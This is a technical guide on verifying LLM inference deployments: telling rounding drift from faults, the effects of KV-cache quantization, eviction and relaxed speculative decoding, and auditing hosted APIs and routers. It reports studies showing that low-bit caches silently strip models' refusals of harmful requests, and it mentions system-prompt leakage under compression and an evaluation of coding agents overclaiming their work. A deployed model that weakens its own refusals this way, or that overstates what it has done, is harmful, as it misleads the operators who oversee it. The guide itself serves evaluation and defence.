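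### Telling drift from a fault

An operator who doesn't need identical text can usually accept rounding drift, but has to rule out faults such as a wrong template or a broken kernel. The most useful sign is the direction in which scores change. Rounding changes right answers to wrong ones about as often as the reverse, so an engine affected only by drift will score a little higher on some tasks and a little lower on others. Yuan and colleagues found no clear pattern in how accuracy changed with GPU count, GPU type or batch size. A fault usually moves most scores in the same direction, typically down.

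The evaluator can check this by running both configurations on several benchmarks and counting how many answers change from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right, as for McNemar's test. If 40 questions changed and drift is the only cause, the two counts will typically differ by about 6, the square root of 40, and seldom by more than 13. Consistently lower scores across benchmarks are also evidence of another cause, since drift alone would put an engine below the reference on all six of six benchmarks only about once in 64 tries.

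The questions must not be limited to ones the reference already answered correctly, because any change in correctness then counts as a loss and harmless drift looks like a fault. A list of prompts that the model previously refused has the same problem. The benchmarks should also cover long prompts and tool calls, because a fault like the tokenizer that cut requests at 2,048 tokens does not affect short questions.

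A first difference at token 50 is compatible with ordinary rounding, but divergence at the first or second token of most replies is not. Across the 12 setups that Yuan and colleagues compared, BF16 texts first diverged after 22 to 104 tokens on average, depending on the model and benchmark. With only two setups, the first divergence would normally come later.

If the direction is unclear, the evaluator can score one finished text in both configurations and check whether the tokens that swapped ranks were nearly tied, as they would be if rounding caused the swap. If both engines support FP32, the evaluator can also repeat the comparison in that format, where rounding differences should almost vanish. A score gap that stays the same size probably comes from a fault.

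## Testing runtime shortcuts that change the computation

Operators can also choose engine settings that replace part of the calculation with a version that needs less compute. The weights stay the same, so the change doesn't show up in the model's name or a hash of its files. These shortcuts can make one kind of answer consistently worse, which may not be visible in an average score.

### Storing the KV cache in fewer bits

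The KV cache grows with every token in a conversation. Llama 3.1 8B stores 2,048 numbers per token in each of its 32 layers, or 128 KiB in total per token in a 16-bit format. At 128,000 tokens the cache takes about 17 GB, slightly more than the model's weights. An 8-bit cache halves that, so a server can handle more users or longer documents on the same hardware. Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues give this as the reason for vLLM's 8-bit option in *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM*.

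The loss depends on both the number of bits and how the numbers share a scale. Suppose a 4-bit cache spreads its 16 levels evenly over one layer's whole range, from −40 to 60. The levels are 6.7 apart, and one of them is zero. If a channel (one position in the key vector) has only values between −1 and 1, they all round to zero. With its own scale, that channel would have levels 0.13 apart.

In vLLM, `--kv-cache-dtype` sets the format of the KV cache. The default, `auto`, keeps the model's own format, according to AWS. The value `fp8` selects e4m3, an 8-bit floating-point format with three fraction bits, compared with two in e5m2 and seven in BF16. Without calibration, vLLM sets every quantization scale to 1.0, but its documentation recommends estimating the scales from a dataset. The documentation also warns that sliding-window layers, which look back over a limited number of recent tokens,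 are more sensitive to quantization. The flag `--kv-cache-dtype-skip-layers` keeps chosen layers in the original format.

The same setting can have different effects on different chips. In vLLM, `fp8` stores the cache in FP8 on both Nvidia GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, but the attention arithmetic runs in FP8 on Nvidia and in BF16 on Trainium.

SGLang's *Quantized KV Cache* describes 8-bit and 4-bit options, but the default is the model's own precision. llama.cpp (`--cache-type-k` and `--cache-type-v`) and Ollama (`OLLAMA_KV_CACHE_TYPE`) have also used 16 bits by default. Copying a vendor's configuration can turn on cache quantization. For example, the file in NVIDIA's *Quick Start Recipe for DeepSeek R1 on TensorRT LLM*, written for NVIDIA's own inference engine, sets both an FP8 cache and speculative decoding.

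The engine may not apply every setting in the launch command. In the vLLM forum thread *I’m sure this has been asked, but what is the proper way*, a user with an RTX 3090 turned on the FP8 cache and saw no memory savings. The reply was that vLLM doesn't support it on that generation of GPU and may fall back to the ordinary cache. If the setting works, the cache's token capacity, which vLLM prints at startup, should roughly double.

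### What smaller caches do to refusals

vLLM's documentation states that e4m3 typically reduces accuracy only minimally, and SGLang's also expects a minimal loss. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, point out that researchers have tested cache compression almost entirely on speed, task accuracy and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. They measured refusals on eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, keeping the weights at 16 bits and rounding only the keys and values. The models answered with greedy decoding, and a separate classifier labelled each reply as a refusal or not.

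The table shows the percentage of 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench test set that six of the models refused.

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.0 | 99.0 | 10.0 | 19.4 | 20.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.1 | 63.3 | 61.9 | 63.5 | 17.7 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 91.9 | 91.5 | 88.5 | 74.6 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.1 | 92.9 | 94.4 | 96.3 | 40.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99.0 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.3 | 8.1 |
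| Qwen2.5 72B | 98.8 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 98.1 | 1.5 |

Quantization to 8 bits has almost no effect, and at 2 bits every model fails. In between, the result depends on the model, so 4 bits may be safe for one model and not for another.

Xu and colleagues emphasise a different measure, the share of originally refused requests that the model answers after compression. At 4 bits, Mistral 7B answered 15.2% of the requests it had originally refused, while its perplexity rose only 3%. This is their main example of a silent failure. But the measure leaves out requests that the model originally answered and then refused. The refusal rates imply that 50 refusals became answers and 44 answers became refusals, so the model became less predictable but hardly more compliant overall.

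Qwen2.5 7B collapsed at 4 bits, but any basic quality test would have caught it. Its perplexity rose from 6.5 to about 45,000, so it could no longer predict ordinary English. It also refused 97% of the harmless questions in XSTest, a test for excessive refusal, up from 5%. Yi 1.5 9B at 3 bits is better evidence of a loss that might not show up in perplexity, because its refusal rate fell by 17 points while its perplexity rose only from 5.3 to 6.7.

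A shortcut can also make a model worse at following instructions without changing how often it refuses, so testing only refusals can miss this. With an 8-bit cache, Qwen2.5 7B refused exactly as often as before, but it followed every instruction on 59.9% of prompts in IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, down from 69.5%.

Most of these runs simulated the smaller cache. For a more realistic test, Xu and colleagues served Qwen2.5 7B in vLLM 0.13.0 and sent it 100 AdvBench prompts. The model refused 99 with the ordinary cache, 93 with e4m3 and 69 with e5m2. Under e4m3, seven refusals became answers and one answer became a refusal (p ≈ 0.035, one-sided McNemar's test). The drop under e5m2 is far too large to be chance. The GPU was an RTX 3090, which is unsupported according to the forum reply, but the setting evidently changed something, because refusals would not have fallen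 by 30 if vLLM had kept the 16-bit cache. Qwen2.5 7B was the most fragile model in the study, so this result is closer to a worst case than a typical one.

Giving each channel its own scale recovers much of the loss. With KIVI, a published method that does this for the keys, Qwen2.5 7B refused 85.8% of AdvBench at 4 bits, compared with 10.0% under the simpler scheme. Gemma 2 9B refused 96.1% at 2 bits, compared with 8.1%. Keeping only Qwen's first two layers at 16 bits cut its lost refusals from 90.3% to 1.9% and used 7% more cache memory. Describing a server's cache as "4-bit" is therefore not enough to predict its refusal rate, which also depends on how the cache is scaled and which layers are quantized.

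There is less evidence on long inputs. Xu and colleagues put 512 to 8,192 tokens of encyclopedia text before the harmful request and found that refusals did not steadily worsen in either model they tried. This doesn't show whether the model can still use facts from a long document. They also ran multi-turn attacks at 4 bits, where Qwen2.5 7B lost 75% of its refusals and Mistral 7B lost none, but Qwen was already broken at that setting.

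*The Impact of Inference Acceleration on Bias of LLMs* (2024) compared bias in model outputs before and after applying several shortcuts, including 4-bit and 8-bit caches, quantized weights and pruning. It concluded that the changes in bias are hard to predict, since the same method can have little effect on one model and a strong effect on another.

### Discarding old cache entries

Eviction deletes some keys and values, so the model can no longer attend to those tokens. Attention computes a weighted average whose weights add up to 1, so deleting one entry raises the weights of the rest. Suppose three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values of 2, 4 and 10. The average is 4.2. If the engine evicts the third token because it has the lowest weight, the other weights grow to 0.625 and 0.375, and the average falls to 2.75.

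*A Probabilistic Interpretation of KV Cache Eviction* (2026) describes this distortion in general terms and proves that eviction is NP-complete, meaning no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Practical methods therefore use rules of thumb, such as keeping the newest tokens and those that have received the most attention so far. A token that got little attention early on may still matter later. For example, an instruction not to reveal a password has no effect until somebody asks for the password.

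*The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) found that instructions degrade at different rates as the engine deletes more of the cache. Prompts with several instructions degraded sooner than prompts with one, partly because the eviction rules removed more of some instructions than of others. The results also depended heavily on the model and the eviction rule. An average score for instruction following can look fine when one important instruction has stopped working, so each instruction needs its own score. The paper also examines whether compression makes a model leak its system prompt.

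A log message about eviction indicates a lossy shortcut only if the engine dropped tokens that are still part of the conversation, as llama.cpp's optional context shifting does. An engine that runs out of room for stored prefixes deletes some and recomputes them when needed, which only takes extra time. Speculative decoding also requires deletion. According to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek R1 MTP Implementation and Optimization*, the engine removes the keys and values of draft tokens that the main model rejected, because keeping them would make the output wrong.

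### Speculative decoding, exact and relaxed

In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large target model checks them in a single pass, so each pass can produce several tokens. The acceptance rule determines whether the output still follows the target model's probabilities.

With the exact rule, the engine accepts a proposed token with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the target's probability for the token and q is the draft's. If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement from the tokens that the draft underrated, in proportion to p − q. Take two possible tokens, A and B:

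| Token | Target p | Draft q | Chance the exact rule accepts it | Output, exact rule | Output, fixed threshold of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The draft model proposes A half the time, and the engine keeps 40% of those proposals, so A comes out with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The draft model proposes B the other half of the time, and the engine always keeps it. In the remaining 0.3 of cases, the engine rejects A and outputs B, because only B has p greater than q. The total for B is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, so the draft model has changed the speed but not the probabilities.

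Suppose that in speculative decoding the target model gives tokens A and B probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and the draft model gives each 0.5. A relaxed rule might accept any token to which the target gives more than 0.1. Both tokens pass, so the engine never rejects anything and outputs each with the draft's probability of 0.5. Token A is now 2.5 times as likely as it is under the target model. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) shows that under threshold rules in general, the target model only determines which tokens are allowed, while how often each one appears depends on the draft model.

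*DIVERSED* (2026) describes relaxed rules as accepting some distance from the target's probabilities in exchange for a lower rejection rate. In the example, the exact rule rejects 30% of proposals and has a distance of 0, while the threshold rule rejects none and has a distance of 0.3.

vLLM and SGLang both support speculative decoding. vLLM 0.26.0 has no relaxed rule, according to Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptance Is Not Speed*, who had to modify its code to test some. TensorRT-LLM does have one. NVIDIA's *Pushing Latency Boundaries* explains that, when an operator enables it, a draft token passes during the model's reasoning if it is among the top few candidates and its probability is within a set distance, delta, of the best one. With a delta of 0.5 and a best token at 0.6, anything above 0.1 could pass. The final answer still uses the strict rule. But the answer depends on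 the reasoning before it, so a model that works out whether to refuse while it reasons would do so under the relaxed rule.

### What relaxed acceptance costs

Wang and colleagues tested five published relaxed acceptance rules for speculative decoding on 12 pairs of target and draft models, with six benchmarks covering maths, programming, chat and long documents. They used vLLM on one H100 GPU at temperature 1.0 and compared each run with exact speculative decoding on the same prompts. At the loosest settings, the engine accepted 1.34 times as many tokens per pass on average, but the replies were 1.54 times as long. In 114 of the 360 combinations of rule, model pair and benchmark, the model needed more passes than with the exact rule, although relaxed rules are meant to reduce them.

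Accuracy fell by at least two points in 198 of the 300 combinations that had a right answer to check. In one extreme case, a rule called CACTUS nearly halved the number of passes for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024, but accuracy fell from 70% to 23%. One of the five rules, which can reject some tokens that the exact rule would accept, lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points on average while using 14% fewer passes.

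The increase in reply length varied widely. The median reply was only 8% longer, and the worst results came from Llama 3.1 8B with a type of drafter called EAGLE, where replies more than tripled in length. With a small Llama model as the drafter, the same target's replies grew by 10%. The increase also depended on temperature. At Qwen's recommended temperature of 0.6, three of the four rules with reported results no longer lengthened Qwen3-8B's replies on two benchmarks.

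Some of the lost accuracy comes from the output limit. Wang and colleagues took 1,132 relaxed runs that were still reasoning near the limit and forced the model to stop and answer. The number of correct answers rose from 126 to 439. On GSM8K, a quarter of Qwen3-8B's replies reached the 2,048-token limit even under the exact rule. A higher limit might recover much of the accuracy, but the longer replies would use up the time the shortcut was supposed to save.

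Using the wrong baseline can make relaxed rules look better than they are. Some of these rules accept only tokens that a sampler filter would keep, and the filter alone can improve answers. *Revisiting Lossy Verification* therefore compares each rule with exact decoding plus the same filter. The table gives the paper's results for a rule called typical acceptance, with Llama 3.1 8B and an EAGLE-3 drafter, averaged over several settings.

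| Benchmark | Exact rule (%) | Exact rule with the filter (%) | Relaxed rule (%) | Speed gain over exact with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 73.2 | 76.1 | 69.8 | 16% |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 59.3 | 62.2 | 56.9 | 9% |
| INCLUDE (multilingual questions) | 35.5 | 36.7 | 27.9 | 23% |
| BFCL (tool calls) | 86.0 | 86.3 | 81.4 | 7% |

The accuracy loss also grows with question difficulty. With another relaxed rule, the gap to the proper baseline was 0.4 points on GSM8K and 6.7 on AIME. An operator who checks only easy questions will probably conclude that the shortcut doesn't reduce accuracy.

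Neither study measured refusals, and the chat benchmark that Wang and colleagues used scored only the first turn. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) compared safety rates with and without speculative decoding, using both the exact rule and typical acceptance, and found a null result in an experiment that it expanded by 48,072 samples. The effect size was 0.024, which is a difference of at most about one percentage point if the scale is Cohen's h, the usual one for comparing two rates.

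This result is reassuring for greedy decoding, but it doesn't carry over to a server that samples at a temperature of 0.6 or 1.0. At temperature 0, all the probability goes to the target's top token, which leaves a relaxed rule little room to do harm. The same paper reports finding no other public data that compare safety with and without ordinary speculative decoding. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) has since measured safety and general ability for the exact rule and six relaxed ones, loosening each relaxed rule in steps. Operators could copy that design, because a rule that is harmless at its strictest setting may be harmful at a setting loose enough to be useful.

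Shortcuts can also interact. Xu and colleagues ran exact-style speculative decoding with Qwen2.5 7B as the target and a 0.5B Qwen as the drafter, and reduced the precision of only the target's cache. At 4 bits, refusals on their own set of harmful requests fell from 63.2% to zero. The acceptance rate for draft tokens fell from 38.8% to 23.5%, which an attentive operator might notice. At 3 bits, refusals were still zero, but the acceptance rate was 43.4%, higher than before the precision was reduced. A high acceptance rate shows only that the two models agree, which they can do even when the text is bad.

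### Approximate top-k, skipped layers and smaller inputs

Finding the 40 largest of 200,000 logits is slow on some chips. An approximate top-k operation speeds this up by splitting the list into blocks and keeping the largest logit in each. If two of the true top 40 fall into the same block, it loses the smaller one. With 1,024 randomly filled blocks, it would miss on average about 0.75 of the 40. The top token always survives in a correct implementation, so the operation can affect greedy decoding only if the implementation is faulty. Anthropic traced part of a 2025 decline in Claude's quality to a fault in this kind of operation.

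Approximate top-k is mainly a concern on Google's TPU chips, where the JAX library has an approximate top-k function with a default target of finding 95% of the true top k. To check for it, the evaluator can save the full logits at a few hundred positions, sort them exactly, and compare the top k with the engine's shortlist. Replies at temperature 0 should also match replies with top-k set to 1, apart from rounding differences.

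Skipping layers, often called early exit, ends the forward pass when an intermediate layer's prediction of the next token seems confident. The model then loses the later layers' corrections, which will matter most where the early prediction is confident and wrong. The common engines run every layer by default. If a system uses the early prediction only as a draft and checks it with the full model under the exact acceptance rule, the output keeps the full model's probabilities. The vLLM flag for skipping layers in cache quantization is unrelated and makes the computation more accurate.

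Prompt compression deletes words that a small model can easily predict, or replaces older messages with a summary. It usually happens in the application or a gateway before the request reaches the engine, so it shows up in the prompt token count but not in the engine's settings. Losing one "not" or "only" can reverse an instruction, so it is worth reading the compressed text.

A similar shortcut for image models is to shrink the image so that it takes fewer tokens. Qwen2.5-VL uses one token for each square of 28 by 28 pixels, so an image of 1,400 by 1,400 pixels takes 2,500 tokens, and the same image at half the width and height takes 625. Many image processors shrink anything above a maximum size by default, and vLLM lets the operator change that maximum. The model still describes the scene well but may misread small print. The token count again reveals the change, and a scanned page with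 a few lines of tiny text makes a good test.

The studies of caches and speculative decoding don't cover these methods, so an operator who uses one has to measure its effect on refusals and long conversations.

### A test plan

The evaluator first turns every shortcut off and runs the whole test twice to measure the noise level. They then turn on one shortcut, confirm from memory use, logs or token counts that it is active, and repeat the test with the same prompts and sampler settings.

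The comparison uses the paired test, item by item, and counts both lost and new refusals. As Mistral 7B's results show, the lost refusals mean little without the new ones. The test set should include harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous, because a damaged model can fail on both. If none of 100 refusals changes, the true rate of lost refusals could still be about 3%, so a service that handles many dangerous requests needs a larger set.

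Most of these problems don't show up in short answers, so the test needs tasks that take thousands of tokens to solve and a generous output limit. The evaluator compares reply lengths and cut-off rates with the shortcut on and off. Tests of relaxed speculative decoding have to use the temperature of the real service. It also helps to score the finished replies with the target model and count the tokens to which it gave less than a 10% chance. Wang and colleagues traced gpt-oss-20b and found that the tokens accepted only by the relaxed rule had a median target probability between 1% and 9% under four of the five rules, and 29% under the fifth, which was nearly harmless. A clear rise in improbable tokens is therefore a warning even when the replies read well.

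Long conversations need a separate test. The first message can contain five or six rules, such as a required format, a forbidden topic and a secret to keep. The evaluator then continues the conversation for 20 or more turns, testing each rule at several points and scoring the rules separately. The evaluator should write the user's messages in advance so that both configurations get the same questions. Some conversations should be long enough to fill most of the context, because an eviction rule may do nothing until the cache is nearly full.

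After testing each shortcut alone, the evaluator tests the combination that users will get. If it does worse than the individual results suggested, the quickest way to find the cause is to turn the shortcuts off one at a time, starting with the cache.

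## Verifying a hosted service you cannot inspect

Many people use open-weight models through a company that runs them on its own servers and charges by the token. The provider chooses the engine, the precision, the chat template and any shortcuts, and often publishes none of these choices. A customer can't read the server's logs or token IDs, but can still measure a few things from outside:

| Hidden part | What the customer can measure |
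|---|---|
| Template and default prompt | The billed prompt tokens for a one-word message, compared with a count from the developer's template |
| Sampler | Whether replies vary less at temperature 0 than at 1 |
| Reasoning setting | The number of reasoning tokens at low and high effort |
| Context limit | Whether the model can repeat a fact from the start of a long conversation |
| Tool-call parser | The share of calls with valid arguments |
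| Precision, kernels and caches | Nothing directly, only scores or text from many replies |

The simple checks are worth running. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) probed 36 endpoints, each one provider's service for either Qwen3.8 27B or Gemma 4 31B. They sent 20 prompts at temperature 0 and at temperature 1 and compared the first 16 tokens of the replies. Six endpoints ignored the temperature setting.

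### The gpt-oss launch

Within days of OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025, about a dozen companies were selling access to the larger model. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models and their hosts, ran it 32 times per provider on AIME 2025 with reasoning set to high. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reproduced the median scores from mid-August and from an update five days later:

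| Provider | August 15 | August 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, Deepinfra, Novita, Together | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Google Vertex | Not listed | 83.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | Not listed |

The leaders typically solved 28 of the 30 problems, Azure 24 and CompactifAI 11.

A Microsoft employee explained that Azure's score came from servers running an older version of vLLM that ignored the request's reasoning setting, so every request ran at medium effort. CompactifAI sells compressed models that it advertises as keeping the original accuracy. Willison thinks the compression is a likely reason for its low score. He found no explanation for Amazon's score.

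Groq and Azure caught up within days. Amazon's score fell by one problem, which could be chance. ndurner reports in the personal newsletter *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* that Amazon trailed the leading provider by 6.3 points on GPQA Diamond and 4.9 on IFBench, and that higher scores have appeared since. A different provider led each benchmark, so small gaps near the top probably mean little.

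### OpenAI's test for hosts

OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* gives three reasons why hosts struggled with the model: the Harmony format, a four-bit weight format that required changes to existing engines, and the need to return the model's reasoning to it between tool calls. Returning the reasoning also depends on the customer's software. Some services put the reasoning in a field called `reasoning`, which OpenAI recommends, and others use `reasoning_content`. If the client and the host use different names, the reasoning may disappear after a tool call without an error.

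The guide's procedure has two stages, a quick test of tool calls and a set of benchmarks:

1. Download OpenAI's gpt-oss repository and install the script in its `compatibility-test` folder.
2. Add the provider to the file `providers.ts`.
3. Run the script. It sends a series of requests that need tools and checks whether the model called the right one and whether the replies have the right structure. A `--streaming` flag tests streamed replies.
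4. Check that there were no invalid requests and that the scores on pass@k and pass^k are both above 90%.
5. Run the repository's benchmark programs on AIME (16 attempts per problem), GPQA (8 attempts) and HealthBench, a set of health conversations (1 attempt), and compare the scores with OpenAI's.

Pass@k usually means the share of test cases where at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k the share where all k succeed. For example, if a model gets each request right 97% of the time and k is 5, it will almost always succeed at least once, but it will succeed all five times in only 86% of cases.

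OpenAI calls the quick test a smoke test and says it doesn't guarantee accuracy. A host with the same fault as Azure would probably pass it, because a model can still call tools at medium effort. The AIME run would be more likely to expose the fault, and comparing reasoning token counts at two effort levels would expose it for a few cents.

The guide's standard is "similar" benchmark results, but it doesn't specify how close they should be. With 480 AIME attempts and a score around 93%, the standard error of the difference between two services is at most about 1.7 points, so a three-point gap could be chance but a ten-point gap could not.

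### Moonshot's verifiers

The K2 Vendor Verifier, which the vLLM engineer used to find the Kimi K2 faults, measures how closely a host's tool use matches that of Moonshot's own service. *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, from the documentation for the testing toolkit EvalScope, describes a version with 2,000 stored conversations, half of Moonshot's full set. Each conversation is labeled with whether Moonshot's service called a tool.

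Trigger F1 compares these decisions with the host's. Let TP be the number of conversations where both services called a tool, FP the number where only the host did, and FN the number where only Moonshot's did:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

Suppose Moonshot's service called a tool in 640 conversations, the host in 600, and both in 500. The host then has 100 false positives and 140 false negatives, so its F1 is 1,000 / 1,240 = 0.81. Schema accuracy is the share of the host's calls whose arguments fit the tool's JSON schema. If 570 of the 600 calls fit, it is 95%.

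EvalScope gives 0.73 as a rough threshold for an acceptable F1 with the Kimi K2 Thinking model. A threshold well below 1 makes sense because at temperature 1.0 the model presumably calls a tool on some attempts at a request and not on others, so even Moonshot's service would not match its own record perfectly. The threshold still excludes crude failures such as always calling a tool, which would score only about 0.49 because Moonshot's service called one in about a third of its replies.

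F1 alone can miss serious faults. After the fixes, vLLM's precision of 82% and recall of 85% gave an F1 of 0.83, but about a quarter of its calls were still invalid. That test used an earlier K2 model, so the 0.73 threshold may not apply exactly, but a check clearly needs both F1 and the share of invalid calls.

In April 2026, Moonshot released a broader Kimi Vendor Verifier alongside its K2.6 model. Kimi's announcement lists six checks:

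| Check | Fault it is meant to expose |
|---|---|
| Pre-verification | The service doesn't enforce the required limits on temperature, top-p and other settings |
| OCRBench (reading text in images) | A broken image pipeline, in a five-minute test |
| MMMU Pro (questions about varied images) | Wrong preparation of images |
| AIME 2025 | KV cache bugs and quantization damage that appear only in long replies |
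| K2VV ToolCall | Wrong decisions about when to call a tool, and invalid arguments |
| SWE-Bench (programming tasks) | Faults that appear only when the model works as a coding agent |

A host must pass the first check before running the rest. Outsiders can't run the SWE-Bench check because Moonshot has not published it. The company says the check depends on a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code.

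Moonshot took about 15 hours to run the full set of checks in sequence on two servers with eight Nvidia H20 GPUs each, or about 240 GPU-hours. A customer testing someone else's service doesn't need the GPUs but pays for the tokens. Much of the cost probably comes from AIME, which repeats 30 problems 32 times and allows up to 98,304 tokens per reply. The repetition makes the score quite precise. Moonshot's service scored 98.4%, and a host that scored 96% would be more than three standard errors below it.

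Moonshot has promised a public leaderboard of vendors, but its announcement gives scores only for its own service. Moonshot says that differences between hosts are widespread. On the earlier verifier, ndurner reports that vendors scored up to 38.45 points below the official service in similarity, and up to 19.08 points below in a comparable test of DeepSeek V3.1. Hosts have some reason to use the new tool, and NVIDIA's model card for Kimi K2.5 includes results from it.

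Moonshot sells access to the same models, so it competes with the companies it tests. Moonshot AI's newsletter *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) also promotes the company's API, citing an outside evaluation in which it did better at tool calls. Moonshot sets the baseline too. A host that runs the weights faithfully but lacks the Enforcer and the ID renaming could lose points. A host that made better decisions about when to call a tool would also lose points, since F1 measures agreement with the baseline. But customers can run five of the six checks themselves, and Moonshot has helped fix the engines its competitors use.

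### Comparing samples of text

A customer can also skip the benchmark and test whether two services write the same kind of text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy. The auditor runs the published weights to get reference replies, sends the same prompts to the host, and counts the positions at which two replies to a prompt have the same token. The statistic is

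average match within the reference + average match within the host − 2 × average match between them

If two replies from the reference model match at 20 of 50 positions on average, two from the host also match at 20, and one from each match at only 14, the auditor adds the first two averages and subtracts twice the third, which gives 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12. If the host ran the same model in the same way, all three averages would be about equal and the result would be near zero. The auditor estimates how large the result can get by chance by repeatedly drawing both samples from the reference model.

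In simulations with 25 prompts, ten replies per prompt and 50 tokens per reply, the test detected quantized or watermarked versions of five models with a median probability of 77.4%. Watermarking slightly changes word choice so that the provider can recognise its own text. The test was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

The researchers then tested 31 endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, accepting either 16-bit or 32-bit weights as genuine. Eleven endpoints failed. Perplexity failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together passed every test. Liang co-founded Together, but the paper states that the researchers shared nothing about the work with the company before publication.

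The test needs fewer replies than a benchmark would. Suppose the original model answers 90% of a benchmark's questions correctly and a damaged version answers 85%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level, each service has to answer

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 680 questions

For a two-point gap, n rises to about 3,800. A paired test on the same questions needs fewer, but the text comparison reached a similar chance of detection with 250 short replies from each service. The most expensive such audit on Wikipedia prompts cost $0.14. However, accuracy and text differences were only moderately related on a programming benchmark (R² = 0.39), so a host can fail the text comparison and still give equally good answers.

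### Hosts that replace only some replies

A dishonest host could send most requests to the advertised model and the rest to a cheaper one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for this. The auditor sends each prompt to the host once, generates many replies to it with the published weights, and ranks the host's reply among them by a score computed from the model's token probabilities. If the models match, the host's replies are equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. Sending each prompt only once also makes the audit harder for the host to recognise.

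Mei and colleagues point out a problem with both tests, which is that honest hosts also change the text by choosing different temperatures, penalties and default prompts. When they recalibrated the tests to accept 16 to 18 such configurations and gave each test 200 requests, neither ever detected a host that replaced 10% of its replies. Their adaptations may have weakened the tests, but a version closer to Gao and colleagues' original, with ten replies per prompt, also detected nothing.

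API-TAIL measures how improbable each reply is under the claimed model. For each token, it subtracts the average surprisal expected at that position from the token's actual surprisal. It sums these differences over the reply and divides the total by its standard deviation. It then picks the single temperature that best centres the whole batch's scores on zero, which corrects for most differences between honest settings. Replies that still score above 3 count as suspicious, and the auditor flags the host if there are more of them than honest configurations would usually produce.

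The next table shows how often API-TAIL detected a simulated host that mixed Qwen3.6 27B, the previous release, into its Qwen3.8 27B replies of up to 400 tokens.

| Share of replies replaced | 100 requests | 200 requests | 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 19% | 30% |
| 10% | 41% | 69% | 93% |
| 25% | 82% | 98% | 100% |

If the older model answers 10% of 200 requests, or about 20, the auditor flags the host only if more than five replies look suspicious. A customer should therefore send about 400 requests for a good chance of catching the substitution. Models from other families were much easier to catch, with at least 99% detected at 200 requests and a 10% share. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 and took two to eight minutes on one GPU.

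The method has clear weaknesses. When the older Qwen model's replies came from its developer's platform, the detection rate on longer replies never exceeded 7%. Endpoints that served four-bit weights passed almost every audit of 30-token replies. An endpoint that openly adds a system prompt failed 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with longer ones, although it may have been running the right weights.

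Qwen's own endpoint applies a presence penalty of about 1.5, according to the researchers' earlier measurements. Before they added penalties to the list of honest configurations, their test flagged this endpoint in 27% of audits. An audit's result therefore depends partly on which settings the auditor accepts.

### Routers

A router offers many models through one API and passes each request to one of several hosts, so the customer may get a different host each time. In the sample studied by *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), 77.1% of default routing configurations used strategies based on performance, such as speed. Under such a strategy, the host can change whenever another becomes faster.

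In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) tested the reproducibility of a common research task. They had eight models classify sentences from British party manifestos by ideology, 100 times per sentence at temperature 0, through OpenRouter and 33 hosts. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of sentences got the same label every time. The same task was perfectly reproducible on their own hardware.

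Choosing one host removes only part of the variation. For five of the eight models, most of the variance arose within individual hosts. Changes in batch size or a mix of server types within a host could explain some of it.

Fixing the host is still necessary, because hosts can differ a lot. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash as a coding agent through two OpenRouter hosts, with ten runs per host in each of five scenarios. On Baidu, the agent missed 61% of the "needles" it was meant to find, compared with 42% on Novita. With 50 runs per host, the statistical significance of that gap would be borderline if each run supplied one result. The researchers' procedure is worth copying in any case. They fixed the host for each run, turned off the router's fallback to other hosts, and checked the host name recorded with the replies. All 200 runs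 on the two models they accessed this way stayed on the intended host.

Fallback to another host mid-task can also leave an agent with a truncated context, and the agent may then make plausible errors that surface several steps later (*ContinuityBench*, 2026). *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026) proposes that services give users a "route receipt" that discloses how they routed a request. Until services do that, a customer who needs repeatable results has to save the host's name and the raw response for every request.

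### When the developer's own service changes

Buying from the developer doesn't guarantee a stable service either. In Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company describes three faults that degraded Claude's replies in August and September 2025:

| Fault | Started | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to servers set up for a one-million-token context | August 5 | Worse replies from Sonnet 4 |
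| Wrong configuration on TPU servers | August 25 | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, and obvious errors in code |
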